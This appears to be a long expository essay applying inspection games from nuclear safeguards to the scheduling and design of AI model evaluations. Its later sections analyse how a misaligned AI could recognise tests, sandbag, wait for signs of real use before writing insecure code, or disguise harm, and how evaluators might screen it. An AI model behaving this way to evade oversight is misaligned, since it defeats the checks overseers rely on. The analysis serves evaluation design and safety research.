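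In the ten-checkpoint example with a penalty of 1, suppose that evaluations miss a violation one time in five (β = 0.2). The effective penalty falls to 0.6, the chance of a test at checkpoint 1 rises slightly to 0.28, and the developer's expected gain rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The effective penalty reaches zero at β = 1/2. Above that, the developer expects to gain from violating even during an evaluation, so it is certain to violate at some point and is equally likely to choose any of the ten checkpoints. The evaluator's best plan is then to test with probability equal to the evaluations left divided by the checkpoints left, which is 3/10 at the start, and the penalty no longer affects the schedule. For a general penalty b, the threshold is b/(b + 1), so with a penalty of nine times the reward, violating during an evaluation stays unprofitable until the miss rate reaches 90%.

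These results treat β as a constant that the inspectee cannot influence, but Burnat and Davidson show how an inspectee might influence it. Their auditor allows for sampling error, and the company can choose to base a report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. At a reported rate of 40%, the smaller sample widens the tolerated gap from about 3 percentage points to nearly 10, so a misreport of five points passes even if the auditor checks every round. An evaluator faces the same problem when a model sandbags.

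False alarms are harder to handle, and Avenhaus and Krieger have a solution with both kinds of error only for a single inspection. In the two-period game at the start of this section, suppose that an inspection of a compliant inspectee raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and that each false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by 1. The probability of inspecting in the first period then rises from 0.33 to 0.37, because false alarms make complying less attractive and the inspector has to compensate.

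Inspector leadership may help here as well. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections with false alarms in which the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures beforehand. Under assumptions they call reasonable, the inspectee then complies. An AI evaluator would have to announce both the odds of a test and the score at which it raises an alarm.

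### Which AI systems fit the game

In Dresher's game, the inspectee chooses when to violate. A developer can do this, and so might an AI agent that works for a company over weeks. If reviewers can study the agent's work on only three days out of ten, an agent that wanted to insert a security hole would have reason to choose carefully which day to do it. It would need to notice the reviews and remember how many had taken place, so an agent that starts each day with no memory of earlier ones cannot wait for the reviews to run out.

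The periods can be events instead of days or equal stretches of training. In Dresher's game they could be tremors, and von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events. A similar approach may suit AI, because a model can change much more in some weeks than in others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company no credit for the frequency of its evaluations, because the company promises them on an "ongoing basis" without saying how often. The review recommends tying evaluations to both elapsed time and growth in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods), partly to allow for abilities that emerge unexpectedly.

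*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise warns that a fixed schedule may miss the times when evaluation matters most. It considers triggering evaluations after events such as a major increase in capability, wider access to tools or a serious incident, but notes that this requires the developer to report those events reliably. This is a serious weakness in a game against the developer, because a developer that decides which events to report also controls which periods the inspector can choose from.

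Dresher's game is a worse fit for an ability that emerges in training, because nobody chooses when the ability arrives and it usually stays. In the game, a violation is over by the next period, so the inspector must inspect while it is happening. A model that learns to break into computer systems at checkpoint 3 will probably still be able to at checkpoint 10, and an evaluation of checkpoint 10 could find the ability. The lottery above is therefore a poor plan for finding such abilities, since it leaves the final checkpoint untested 48% of the time.

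An evaluator worried about both kinds of problem could always test checkpoint 10 and use the lottery to place the other two evaluations among the first nine checkpoints. This raises the expected gain from violating from 0.48 to 0.61 for a developer that chooses when to violate and leaves no lasting trace. For a company testing its own model, that increase seems well worth accepting, because the final checkpoint is the one most likely to reach users. The choice is harder for a public body that distrusts the company.

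### Going back to saved checkpoints

An evaluator who skips a checkpoint during training can test it after the run has finished, provided that somebody saved it, and can test it again a year later with better methods. This is an advantage over arms inspection, where an inspector cannot go back to see a site as it was on the day of a missed visit. The evaluator can still run only a limited number of evaluations, but they don't have to happen at set times during the run.

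This lets the evaluator choose each test based on what earlier ones found. Suppose the evaluator tests checkpoint 10 first and finds a dangerous ability. If the ability persists after it first appears, and the evaluation never misses it, a test of checkpoint 5 shows which half of the run it appeared in. A third test narrows its first appearance to at most three checkpoints. If the first test finds nothing, the evaluator can use the other two evaluations to test checkpoint 10 again with different methods, or to test earlier checkpoints in case the developer removed a dangerous ability.

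Testing later also prevents the inspectee from counting inspections. If the evaluator draws three of the ten saved checkpoints after the run, a developer whose violation left a mark on only one of them has a 30% chance of being caught, whichever checkpoint it is. With a penalty equal to the reward, its expected gain falls only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.40, but higher penalties can deter it completely. Avenhaus and Krieger's results imply that, with three inspections in ten periods, an inspectee who cannot react to inspections has no reason to violate once the penalty exceeds 7/3 of the reward. No finite penalty completely deters an inspectee who can count, because it always has some chance of reaching a point where no inspections remain. If the evaluator can go back to old checkpoints and may get money for more evaluations later, the inspectee can never be sure it has reached that point.

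The advantage is smaller if the developer stores the checkpoints, because it could hand over a cleaned copy or fail to save the one that matters. A public body would need proof that a file is the one saved at the time, such as a digital fingerprint that the body recorded during training. Even an authentic checkpoint contains only the model, so it does not show what the company's staff used the model for or what an agent did on a day when nobody kept its logs.

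Going back also does not help much against a model that consistently withholds an ability, unless the later evaluation uses a method the model cannot defeat in the same way.

Above all, going back cannot undo the delay, during which the company may have used the model and built further training on it. Dresher's game leaves this out because a violation is either caught in the period when it occurs or never caught. When early detection matters, the inspector needs a game whose payoff depends on when the violation is detected.

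## Unannounced inspections in nuclear safeguards

A state that secretly takes plutonium from a civilian store needs time to turn it into a weapon. Inspectors want to find out before it succeeds, so many of the games that model their work use the detection time as the payoff.

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) dates the first IAEA field inspection to 1962. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In the European Union, a second inspectorate, Euratom, checks the same plants for the European Commission.

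### What inspectors look for and how fast

The aims of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement are timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) explain how inspectors quantify these aims. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The deadline for detection is based on the conversion time, which is the time it takes to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Detection times ranged from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium to three months for spent reactor fuel.

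Detection probability depends on how much an inspector can check. At Lingen in northern Germany, a power station stores its spent fuel in sealed casks, and inspectors look for broken seals. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements with about 5 kg of plutonium each, far more than a significant quantity, so a violator would need to open only one cask. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a day's visit leaves two to three hours for these checks. In a store with 100 casks, an inspector can therefore check 24 to 36 seals and has a 24 to 36% chance of finding a single broken one.

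Under the traditional system, inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom visited each German store of this kind four times a year, once to verify the whole inventory and three times for routine interim checks. The IAEA then proposed to keep the annual inventory and replace its routine checks with random ones. Each store would have a 20% chance of an interim inspection in any year, with 24 hours' notice. With 16 such stores in Germany, the IAEA would need four interim inspections a year instead of 48, because three at different stores would give each store a chance of just under 19%. Euratom planned one interim inspection a year at each store, either unannounced or at short notice. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the two bodies did not justify the 20% figure in their agreement.

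The German proposals were part of a wider move to "integrated safeguards", which combine all the measures available to the IAEA in a state and let the agency drop some scheduled visits. Hiroshima for Peace counts 69 states without nuclear weapons under integrated safeguards at the end of 2021. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors now emphasize the "State as a whole" more and fit their approach to each state. The German numbers are therefore one example of how unannounced inspections were introduced, and plants elsewhere may have quite different arrangements.

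### Four groups of assumptions

When inspectors visit less often, the timing of each visit matters more. The best timing depends on assumptions about the inspector and the inspected party, and Avenhaus and Krieger sort these assumptions into four groups.

| Group | Possible assumptions |
|---|---|
| **Planning** | Both sides fix their plans before the year starts; both decide as it goes on; only the operator decides as it goes on |
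| **Time** | Inspections on a few possible dates; inspections at any time |
| **Aim** | Detection as early as possible; detection within a critical time |
| **Errors** | None; missed violations only; missed violations and false alarms |

These options give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 models. Avenhaus and Krieger solve four of them in detail. In all four, inspections can miss violations and the aim is early detection. They leave out false alarms, partly because inspectors at a cask store can resolve them on the spot. Dresher's game also fits the scheme. It is a critical-time game in which both sides decide as they go.

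Most of these assumptions concern facts about the plant and the people who run it, but the inspector chooses the aim. A critical time seems closer to the purpose of safeguards, because once a state has a bomb, it hardly matters whether inspectors find out a week or a month later. Avenhaus and Krieger still prefer early detection for practical use. They doubt that the international community would react within the conversion time, since a serious response may take weeks or months. They also think a critical time is mainly useful for working out what deters a state, which requires estimates of the state's gains and losses that nobody had made.

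An evaluator of an AI model has a critical time if detection would come too late after a certain date. Publishing the model's weights sets such a date, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If the model is used only inside the company, each week without detection adds some risk, so earlier detection is better.

### One inspection on one of three dates

Suppose that inventories at the start and end of the year catch every violation, and that Euratom visits a store at the end of each of the first three quarters (dates 1, 2 and 3). An IAEA inspector joins one of these visits, and the operator does not know which. Both sides plan before the year begins. Avenhaus and Krieger justify this assumption for the operator on the grounds that a diversion requires technical preparation.

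The operator will start either just after the opening inventory (date 0) or just after one of the visits, since any later start only shortens the time before detection. If the IAEA inspection never misses a violation, the detection times in quarters are:

| | Inspection at date 1 | Inspection at date 2 | Inspection at date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start at date 0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Start at date 1** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
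| **Start at date 2** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Start at date 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inspector who always came at date 2 would give the operator two quarters before detection. The best plan is to choose at random among dates 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. This reduces the expected detection time to 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months.

These probabilities follow from a simple relation in Krieger (2008), *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*. An operator who postpones the start from date 0 to date 1 loses a quarter, because the closing inventory stays on the same date. But if the inspector comes at date 1, the operator avoids the inspection and gains three quarters. The loss and the gain balance if the inspector comes at date 1 with probability 1/3. An operator who postpones from date 1 to date 2 loses another quarter but gains two if the inspector comes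 at date 2, so the balancing probability is 1/2. Date 3 would be equally attractive only if the inspector were certain to come then, but the remaining probability is 1/6, so the operator never starts at date 3.

Suppose that the inspector must detect the violation within one quarter. Every entry above 1 in the table then counts as a failure. If the operator starts at date 0, 1 or 2, the inspector succeeds only by inspecting at the next date. The best plan gives each date a probability of 1/3, so the inspector succeeds one time in three.

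An inspector who is unsure which aim is right can check how well each plan serves the other aim. Equal probabilities raise the maximum expected detection time from 11/6 to 2 quarters, an increase of 9%. The plan of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 raises the probability that an operator who starts at date 2 escapes timely detection from 2/3 to 5/6. Equal probabilities are therefore the safer choice. Avenhaus and Krieger similarly find that, when the payoffs of both games are on a common scale, penalties high enough to deter a violation in the critical-time game also deter it in the other game.

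Inspections that are likely to miss violations should take place earlier. If the inspector is likely to miss a violation, the operator does best to start it at once and have the whole year, so the inspector should come as soon as possible. Once the non-detection probability β exceeds 2/3, the best plan is always to come at date 1, and randomising no longer helps.

Inspections of a cask store can easily have such a low chance of detecting a violation that the inspector should not randomize their dates. Avenhaus and Krieger consider an inspector who has two hours to check seals in a store of 100 casks. They set β, the probability of missing a violation, at 0.24 and conclude that the inspector should choose randomly between dates 1 and 2. But by their own formula, 0.24 is the probability of detection, so β is 0.76. The inspector should therefore always come at date 1, and the expected detection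 time is 3.3 quarters, not the 2.1 that follow from their figure. An evaluator whose tests usually miss a withheld capability is in the same position and would gain more from better tests than from less predictable dates.

### One inspection at any time of the year

A single inspection becomes more effective when there are more possible dates for it. Krieger calculates that, again for inspections that never miss, the best expected detection time falls from 0.46 of a year with three possible dates to 0.41 with seven, 0.39 with twelve and 0.37 with a hundred.

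If the inspector can come at any moment, the reasoning about postponement still works. Measure time t as a fraction of the year. An operator who postpones the start by a moment loses that moment at the end of the year, but gains the whole remaining time, 1 − t, if the inspector comes in between. The two balance if the inspection date has the probability density

f(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The total probability reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspector never comes after about 19 August. An operator who waits until then has the remaining 1/e of the year, or about 0.37, free of inspections. Every earlier start gives the same expected time to detection, about four and a half months. The inspector can choose a date by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and coming at time 1 − e^(−u), which is 24 May for u = 0.5.

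The result holds only if the operator cannot react to the inspection. This may be because the violation needs long preparation or because the inspector works out of sight. Avenhaus and Krieger give remote surveillance as an example of the second case in their 2020 monograph.

An operator who sees the inspector come and go can start a violation right afterwards and go undetected until the end of the year. If the inspection takes place at time t, measured in years, a violation that starts at the beginning of the year is detected after t, and one that starts just after the inspection is detected after 1 − t. The inspector minimizes the longer of these times by inspecting mid-year, at t = 1/2, which gives a detection time of half a year. The inspector can even announce this date, since the operator gains nothing by knowing it. A random date that averages mid-year gives the same expected detection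 time.

With two inspections, the detection time falls to 0.33 if the operator can see them and to 0.21 if it cannot. Suppose a training run has ten checkpoints, and the evaluator always tests the last one and can test two others. If one treats the run as continuous, a violation goes undiscovered for about three checkpoints when the developer can see the evaluations and about two when it cannot. If the developer can see them, the best schedule spaces the evaluations evenly, which is close to a simple timetable of checkpoints 4, 7 and 10.

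For k visible inspections that each miss a violation with probability β, the formulas of Avenhaus and Krieger for up to three inspections all come to

detection time = 1 / (1 + k(1 − β)).

Detection time depends only on k(1 − β), the number of inspections times the probability that each detects a violation, so one thorough inspection is worth two that are half as likely to detect it. At a store with 100 casks, checking 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits gives a detection time of about 0.56 years. Which is cheaper depends on the fixed cost of a visit. Two short evaluations of an AI model can replace one long one only if their misses are independent. The misses are not independent when the model consistently withholds a capability.

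### What secrecy about the date is worth

Avenhaus and Krieger advise authorities that cannot agree on a model to assume that the operator sees the inspections and can start a violation at any time. Inspectors may then announce their inspections, which they admit may seem a surprising conclusion for a detailed study of unannounced ones. The advice is cautious because a single mid-year inspection never leaves a violation undetected for more than half a year. An inspector who draws a hidden date by the formula above, wrongly assuming that the operator cannot see the inspection, does worse. That date falls 0.37 of the way through the year on average, so an operator who waits for the inspection has an average of 0.63 of the year left.

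Both plans were designed against somebody who picks the moment to start. A capability that emerges in training usually has no such person behind it. Suppose instead that something begins at a random time, with every moment of the year equally likely. It begins before an inspection at time t with probability t, and then goes undetected for t/2 on average. Otherwise, it begins after the inspection and goes undetected for (1 − t)/2 on average. The mean delay is

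t²/2 + (1 − t)²/2.

This expression is smallest, at 0.25, when the inspection is in mid-year. Its average over the hidden random date is 0.30. Random timing therefore makes the delay 20% longer, partly because the date varies and partly because it is earlier than mid-year on average.

| Expected detection time, as a share of the year | Inspection in mid-year | Random date with density 1/(1 − t) |
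|---|---|---|
| **Somebody chooses the start but cannot react to the inspection** | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| **Somebody chooses the start and can wait for the inspection** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **The start is random** | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The random date does better only in the first row. Suppose an evaluator can hide the test but does not know whether anybody is choosing the start. The random date then has the lower expected delay if the probability that somebody is choosing the start exceeds about 28%. When a company tests its own model for abilities nobody planned to introduce, that probability is probably well below 28%, so the company should space its evaluations evenly.

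A public body may have more reason to suspect a deliberate choice. But if it needs the company's help to run the evaluation, the company will see it happen, and an evenly spaced schedule is again better. Random dates are most useful for tests that the company cannot observe or has no time to react to, such as tests through a public interface.

### Penalties that deter a violation

So far, the operator was certain to violate at some point, and the inspector could only limit the damage. To find out when an operator would rather comply, Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a violation brings a gain of d for each year it goes undetected and a penalty b on discovery, which comes at the end of the year at the latest. Compliance brings neither. The operator therefore complies if

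expected detection time < b/d.

Suppose a violation is worth 100 per year to the operator. If the penalty is above 100, the inventory at the end of the year is enough to deter it, without any interim inspection. Adding one mid-year inspection lowers the penalty needed to a little over 50, and holding that inspection on a secret random date lowers it to a little over 37. Secrecy about the date therefore matters only if the penalty is between about 37 and 50. With a smaller penalty, one inspection a year cannot deter the operator, and with a larger one, an announced inspection also works.

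A higher penalty also gives the inspector a wider choice of dates. If the penalty is 60, an announced inspection at any time between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way through the year deters the violation. The inspector can choose a date without knowing the exact penalty or gain, because the plan that is best against a determined violator also deters any operator whom the inspection can deter.

Deterrence requires a larger penalty when the inspector must detect a violation within a critical time. In the example with three dates, the inspector catches only one violation in three before that deadline, so the penalty for timely detection must be more than twice the gain from a violation that is not detected by then.

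### What safeguards rely on besides timing

Inspectors combine unannounced visits with other safeguards. Operators declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations using accounting records, seals and cameras. Several of these other safeguards have some counterpart for AI models.

| Support | In nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Operators report their stocks, deliveries and plant designs | Developers report their training runs, models and test results |
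| **Material accounts** | Inspectors compare the stock on the books with the stock in the plant | None for capabilities; a partial one for computing power |
| **Seals** | A broken seal reveals that somebody has opened a cask | A changed digital fingerprint reveals that somebody has altered a checkpoint |
| **Cameras** | Recordings cover the time between visits | Logs of training and use, if the developer cannot edit them |
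| **Access rights** | States grant them by treaty | A law or contract would have to grant them |
| **Consequences** | Other states can impose sanctions | Developers or public bodies would have to commit to them |

Declarations are the easiest part of nuclear safeguards to copy for AI. Developers' system cards already include some of the information they would declare, but a declaration is useful to an inspector only if it contains claims the inspector can check. At a nuclear fuel factory, the operator measures all the material, and inspectors repeat some of the measurements on random samples with their own instruments. An AI evaluator could similarly rerun a random selection of the tests a developer has reported.

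Seals also have a good equivalent for AI systems. Older metal seals sat on top of casks about six metres high, so inspectors had to use a lifting platform and spend time close to radioactive fuel. Inspectors could check fibre-optic seals at eye level, and they can read newer electronic ones from outside the hall. Comparing the digital fingerprint of a checkpoint is easier still, and an evaluator could do it for every checkpoint instead of a sample of 24 in 100. However, an evaluator cannot tell from a matching fingerprint whether somebody has copied the model.

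According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the IAEA can give 24 hours' notice of some inspections because cameras cover the time between the notice and the inspector's arrival, and the inspector reviews the recordings first. An AI evaluator who has to request access in advance could similarly review logs of what happened to the model after the request. These logs would have to be ones the developer cannot alter, which is harder to arrange than a camera in a storage hall.

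The IAEA's access varies among states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for that year covered only "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, and only the material, facilities and other items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only the models that a developer submits cannot draw conclusions about the others.

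Material accounts have the weakest counterpart for AI systems, and the games in this section depend on them most. Opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal the closing stock, so missing material leaves a gap. Measurement errors make the gap harder to detect at a fuel factory that may process up to 650 tonnes of uranium a year. An interim inspection there can find an anomaly, but only the balance at the end of the year can show that material is missing. At a cask store, by contrast, an inspector who finds a broken seal can check the contents of the cask immediately.

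A model that acquires a dangerous capability leaves no such gap, because nothing has gone missing. An inspector could compare the computing power that a company's chips can supply with the amount its declared training runs used. The comparison might reveal a secret run, but not what a model learned in a declared one.

An evaluation of the last checkpoint can therefore replace the closing inventory only if the model cannot hide the capability from it. Otherwise, the capability may go undetected long after the training run ends, and the limits of 0.37 and 0.5 no longer apply.

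## What random testing achieves when the system can recognise a test

An operator who has broken the seal on a cask and removed fuel has no time to put the fuel back and repair the seal once an inspector arrives, even if the operator recognises the inspector at once. An evaluation of an AI model instead looks for something the model produces during the evaluation, such as a working exploit. A model that recognises the test can withhold it, and needs no warning or time to prepare.

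Random test dates therefore work only against people who need time to prepare. They can stop a developer from swapping in a harmless checkpoint before the evaluators arrive, but they don't help against a model that can recognise a test from its questions. For such a model, evaluators must make the content of the test hard to distinguish from real use.

Randomising helps in an inspection game because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. A model that recognises a test can respond to the inspector's choice. The Munich ticket game shows how much this weakens random checks. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, the company had to check one passenger in twenty to make fare dodging unattractive. Suppose that passengers can spot nine inspectors out of ten in time to buy a ticket. A passenger who sees no inspector is then less likely to be checked, so the company must check 34% of passengers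 to keep them paying. If passengers spot 99 inspectors out of 100, it must check 84%. If they spot every inspector, no rate of checking works, because they buy a ticket whenever an inspector appears and travel free the rest of the time.

### Recognising every test or none

Kovařík and colleagues work out how the ability to recognise tests changes the argument about the coding assistant that may prefer to write insecure code. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes all of them, and then uses it 10,000 times. In the naive argument, the odds of misalignment were below 1 in 20,000 because the assistant's rate of insecure code was treated as fixed. Kovařík and colleagues instead let the assistant choose its rate.

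Suppose first that the assistant recognises every test. If it is misaligned, it writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code in all 10,000 real tasks. An aligned assistant would have the same test record, so the odds of misalignment remain one to one. The tests do show that the assistant can write secure code, which is useful if the developer was worried about incompetence.

The evaluator may still have some influence over such a system through what happens after the test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a developer who sets a model's permissions, such as a spending limit, according to its score. A strong model can get any score that a weak model can, but not the other way round. The model is also biased towards spending more than the developer would like, and the developer wants a tighter limit for a more biased model.

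If stronger models are less biased, the developer can give higher limits for higher scores. No model gains by underperforming, and the developer does as well as if it knew every model's ability and bias. If stronger models are more biased, the developer would like to give them lower limits, but then a strong model can underperform and receive the higher limit meant for a weak one. The developer's best option is then to set the same limit for every model, so it gains nothing from the evaluation. Safety policies that add restrictions as dangerous capabilities increase are closer to the second case. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the harm from a possibly misaligned AI without detection, by controlling its information and its discretion.

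Now suppose that the tests match real use so closely that the assistant cannot tell them apart. It also remembers nothing from one task to the next, a condition that game theorists call imperfect recall. It must then settle on one probability p of writing insecure code and apply it everywhere. Suppose that each insecure program in real use is worth 1 to a misaligned assistant, and that secure code is worth nothing to it, the same as never being released. Its expected gain is the chance of passing all the tests times the number of insecure programs it then writes:

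(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

This is largest at p = 1/1,001. If p were higher, the tests would expose the assistant too often, and if it were lower, the assistant would gain too little from its release.

At this rate, a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, and then writes about ten insecure programs in 10,000 tasks. An assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned, so the clean record is much weaker evidence than the naive argument suggested. But the tests have also reduced the damage from 10,000 insecure programs to about ten.

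Running more tests reduces the number of insecure programs a misaligned assistant writes, but doesn't make the assistant more likely to be caught. With 10,000 tests, one that passes writes one insecure program on average instead of ten. It still passes 37% of the time, because it lowers its rate of insecure programs in proportion to the number of tests.

### Signs that a system can wait for

Most tests probably fall between these extremes. Kovařík and colleagues borrow a model of partial recognition from Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024). In this model, each task either carries an unmistakable sign of what it is or gives no information. It matters a great deal whether the signs appear in the tests or in real use.

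Suppose that 90% of the tests contain a sign that they are tests, and real tasks never do. The assistant behaves well in the tests it recognises, which leaves about 100 that it doesn't recognise. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, it then writes insecure code in about 1% of the tasks that lack such a sign. Its chance of passing is still 37%, but after release it writes ten times as many insecure programs as it would if it couldn't recognise any tests.

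Suppose instead that the assistant can never recognise a test, but can recognise 1% of real tasks as real, perhaps because they include a login that works on a company's live systems. It can then write insecure code in those 100 or so tasks and secure code everywhere else, and be certain to pass every test.

| What a misaligned assistant recognises | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs in 10,000 real tasks, if it passes |
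|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 37% | 10 |
| **90% of tests** | 37% | 100 |
| **99% of tests** | 37% | 1,000 |
| **1% of real tasks** | 100% | 100 |
| **Everything** | 100% | 10,000 |

In the fourth row, the assistant would pass a million tests just as easily. Extra tests can even make discovery less likely. With only 50 tests, the assistant would find it worthwhile to sometimes misbehave in tasks without a sign, and the tests would expose it 39% of the time. With 99 or more, that risk is no longer worth taking, so the assistant misbehaves only when it sees a sure sign, and the tests never expose it. The extra tests stop the misbehaviour in tasks without a sign, but this lowers the expected number of insecure programs only from about 120 to 100, and no number of tests can lower it further.

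Kovařík and colleagues describe the assistant as waiting for a green flag, a sign that a task is real. When the signs are in the tests, their absence is a yellow flag, since a task without a sign is more likely to be real. If nearly every test has a sign (more than 99.9% of them in this example), the assistant misbehaves whenever it doesn't see one. The few tests without a sign can then catch it, so adding more of these tests still helps.

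An evaluator can deal with a green flag by adding it to some of the tests or by removing it from real use. Adding it to tests is difficult when the flag is access to something real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to forecast. Removing the flag from real use, which Kovařík and colleagues mention as an option, means restricting what the released system can see or do until real use resembles the tests. This would make many systems less useful, and the developer would have to keep the restriction for as long as it relied on the test results.

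### Screening and disciplining

The coding assistant example assumes that a misaligned system loses nothing by behaving well. Chen and colleagues mostly study a more hostile system, which would rather never be released than be released and behave well. In real use, it gains w from behaving badly and loses 1 from behaving well. The inspector can only choose how many tests to run and whether to release the system afterwards. It cannot punish the system or restrict what it does after release.

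If the system has imperfect recall and cannot tell tests from real use, it must behave well with the same probability x in every episode. Suppose that the inspector releases it only after N good results out of N. The system's expected payoff is

x^N × [w − (w + 1)x],

and the best choice is

x = N/(N + 1) × w/(w + 1).

However many tests there are, x stays below w/(w + 1), because a system that behaved well more often than that would lose by being released. So each test has at least a 1/(w + 1) chance of exposing a misaligned system, and enough tests will almost certainly expose it. If w = 1, about one misaligned system in 2,700 passes ten tests. If w = 9, the system has more to gain from patience, and 13% pass ten tests, but only about one in 100,000 passes a hundred.

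Tests have a screening effect when they expose a misaligned system before release, and a disciplining effect when they lead a misaligned system that passes to behave well some of the time in real use. Which effect is larger depends largely on how much the system loses by behaving well. The coding assistant lost nothing by being cautious, so it could keep its 37% chance of passing, and extra tests only disciplined it. If secure code were worth even 1% as much to it as insecure code, 99 tests would be enough to make it write secure code every time, and the tests would never expose it. An evaluator rarely knows which of these systems is being tested, so a clean record could mean that the system is aligned or that the tests are restraining it.

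Sometimes the inspector prefers to discipline a misaligned system even when it could screen the system out. Suppose that w = 9, and that the inspector gains 1 from good behaviour in real use and loses 1 from bad behaviour. A misaligned system will accept release if it has to behave well at most 90% of the time, and the inspector benefits from releasing any system that behaves well more than half the time. With many tests, the inspector can announce that it will release any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 90%. A misaligned system then behaves slightly better than the cutoff, gets released, and continues at the same rate because it cannot tell that the tests have ended. If the system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, the inspector's expected payoff is close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for perfect screening.

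This requires commitment. Without it, an inspector who believed that even a misaligned system behaved well 90% of the time would want to release it whatever the tests showed, and then the system would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the inspector can do no better than perfect screening. Screening still works in that case, because an inspector who has just seen such a system behave badly does not want to release it.

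For dangerous capabilities, screening seems more relevant than disciplining. A system that helps with a cyberattack in one case out of ten is hardly worth having, however helpful it is in the other nine. In the model, disciplining is worthwhile only if the system's gain from bad behaviour multiplied by the inspector's gain from good behaviour exceeds 1, where each loses 1 from the opposite behaviour. When one misuse could do great harm, the inspector's gain is very small relative to its loss.

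### Imperfect disguises

Few evaluators could make tests identical to real use. Chen and colleagues therefore let the system see clues about whether it is being tested. They find that screening still works, provided every clue that can occur in real use also occurs in tests with some minimum frequency. This holds even if the clues are quite accurate and are correlated from one test to the next.

A misaligned system cannot behave well with probability above w/(w + 1) after every clue, since it would then lose by being released. So after at least one clue, it misbehaves with probability at least 1/(w + 1). That clue keeps recurring as the inspector adds tests, and the system eventually misbehaves in a test.

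Random testing takes more tests when the system has better clues. Suppose that w = 1, and that both tests and real tasks look like what they are 90% of the time. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, about 0.1% of misaligned systems then get through 100 tests. If 99% of tests look like tests, it takes about 1,000 tests to get the same result. An evaluator can therefore put whatever the system would take for a sign of real use in only a small share of tests, as long as they run many tests. This doesn't work when the sign is the login to a live system, because that login appears in no test.

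The result also depends on the evaluator recognising bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues give the misaligned system in their game a third option, which is to do harm that the evaluator cannot distinguish from good behaviour. A system with this option never chooses to behave well, because the disguised harm benefits it more and is no more likely to be caught. Sandbagging raises the same problem, because it can look like a lack of ability.

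Chen and colleagues list three conditions that a task should meet: the evaluator can simulate it, can judge the result, and can be sure that the system's actions have consequences only in real use. They give the proof of a mathematical conjecture as an example of a result that is easy to judge. Long projects that involve planning are often the most valuable uses of an AI system, but they may be hard to judge and to simulate convincingly.

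Imperfect recall is easier to arrange for software than for people. An evaluator can run many copies of a model from the same saved state, and no copy has any record of what the others did. An agent that keeps notes from one day to the next, however, has a record of earlier tests, just as a nuclear operator remembers every inspection.

### A random number of tests

An inspector can also keep a system with a perfect memory uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random and keeping it secret, though each episode must still look as if it could be real. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and the inspector releases the system after the last test if it has behaved well throughout. Chen and colleagues show that a misaligned system should then misbehave in the first episode. Every episode has the same 1% chance of being the real one, so waiting gains nothing and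 adds to the risk of behaving well in the real one. The system succeeds only if the inspector drew zero tests, which happens 1% of the time.

The inspector can instead encourage good behaviour by making later episodes more likely to be the real one. If w = 9, each possible episode should be a ninth more likely than the one before. It is then worthwhile for the system to wait until the last possible episode to misbehave. When the schedule is long, real use comes before that episode about 90% of the time, and the system behaves well during it.

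Both schemes require the inspector to keep to the number of tests drawn. An inspector that draws zero must release the system at once, even though a misaligned system would then misbehave immediately. The inspector would rather run a test first, unless it was already willing to release an untested system. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) notes the opposite temptation in a general model of testing, where some of the best policies require an employer to keep testing when it would rather hire or fire immediately.

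Chen and colleagues argue, working backwards from the last possible episode, that the tests become worthless without commitment. In that episode, the system knows that no tests remain, so a misaligned system is certain to misbehave. The inspector will therefore release the system only if misalignment seems unlikely. But if a misaligned system would also have behaved well in every test so far, the clean record is no evidence against misalignment. An inspector who was too worried to release the system before the tests is just as worried now, and doesn't release it. The previous episode then becomes the last one in which release is possible. Repeating this reasoning leads back to the first episode, where the inspector can rely only on what it believed before testing.

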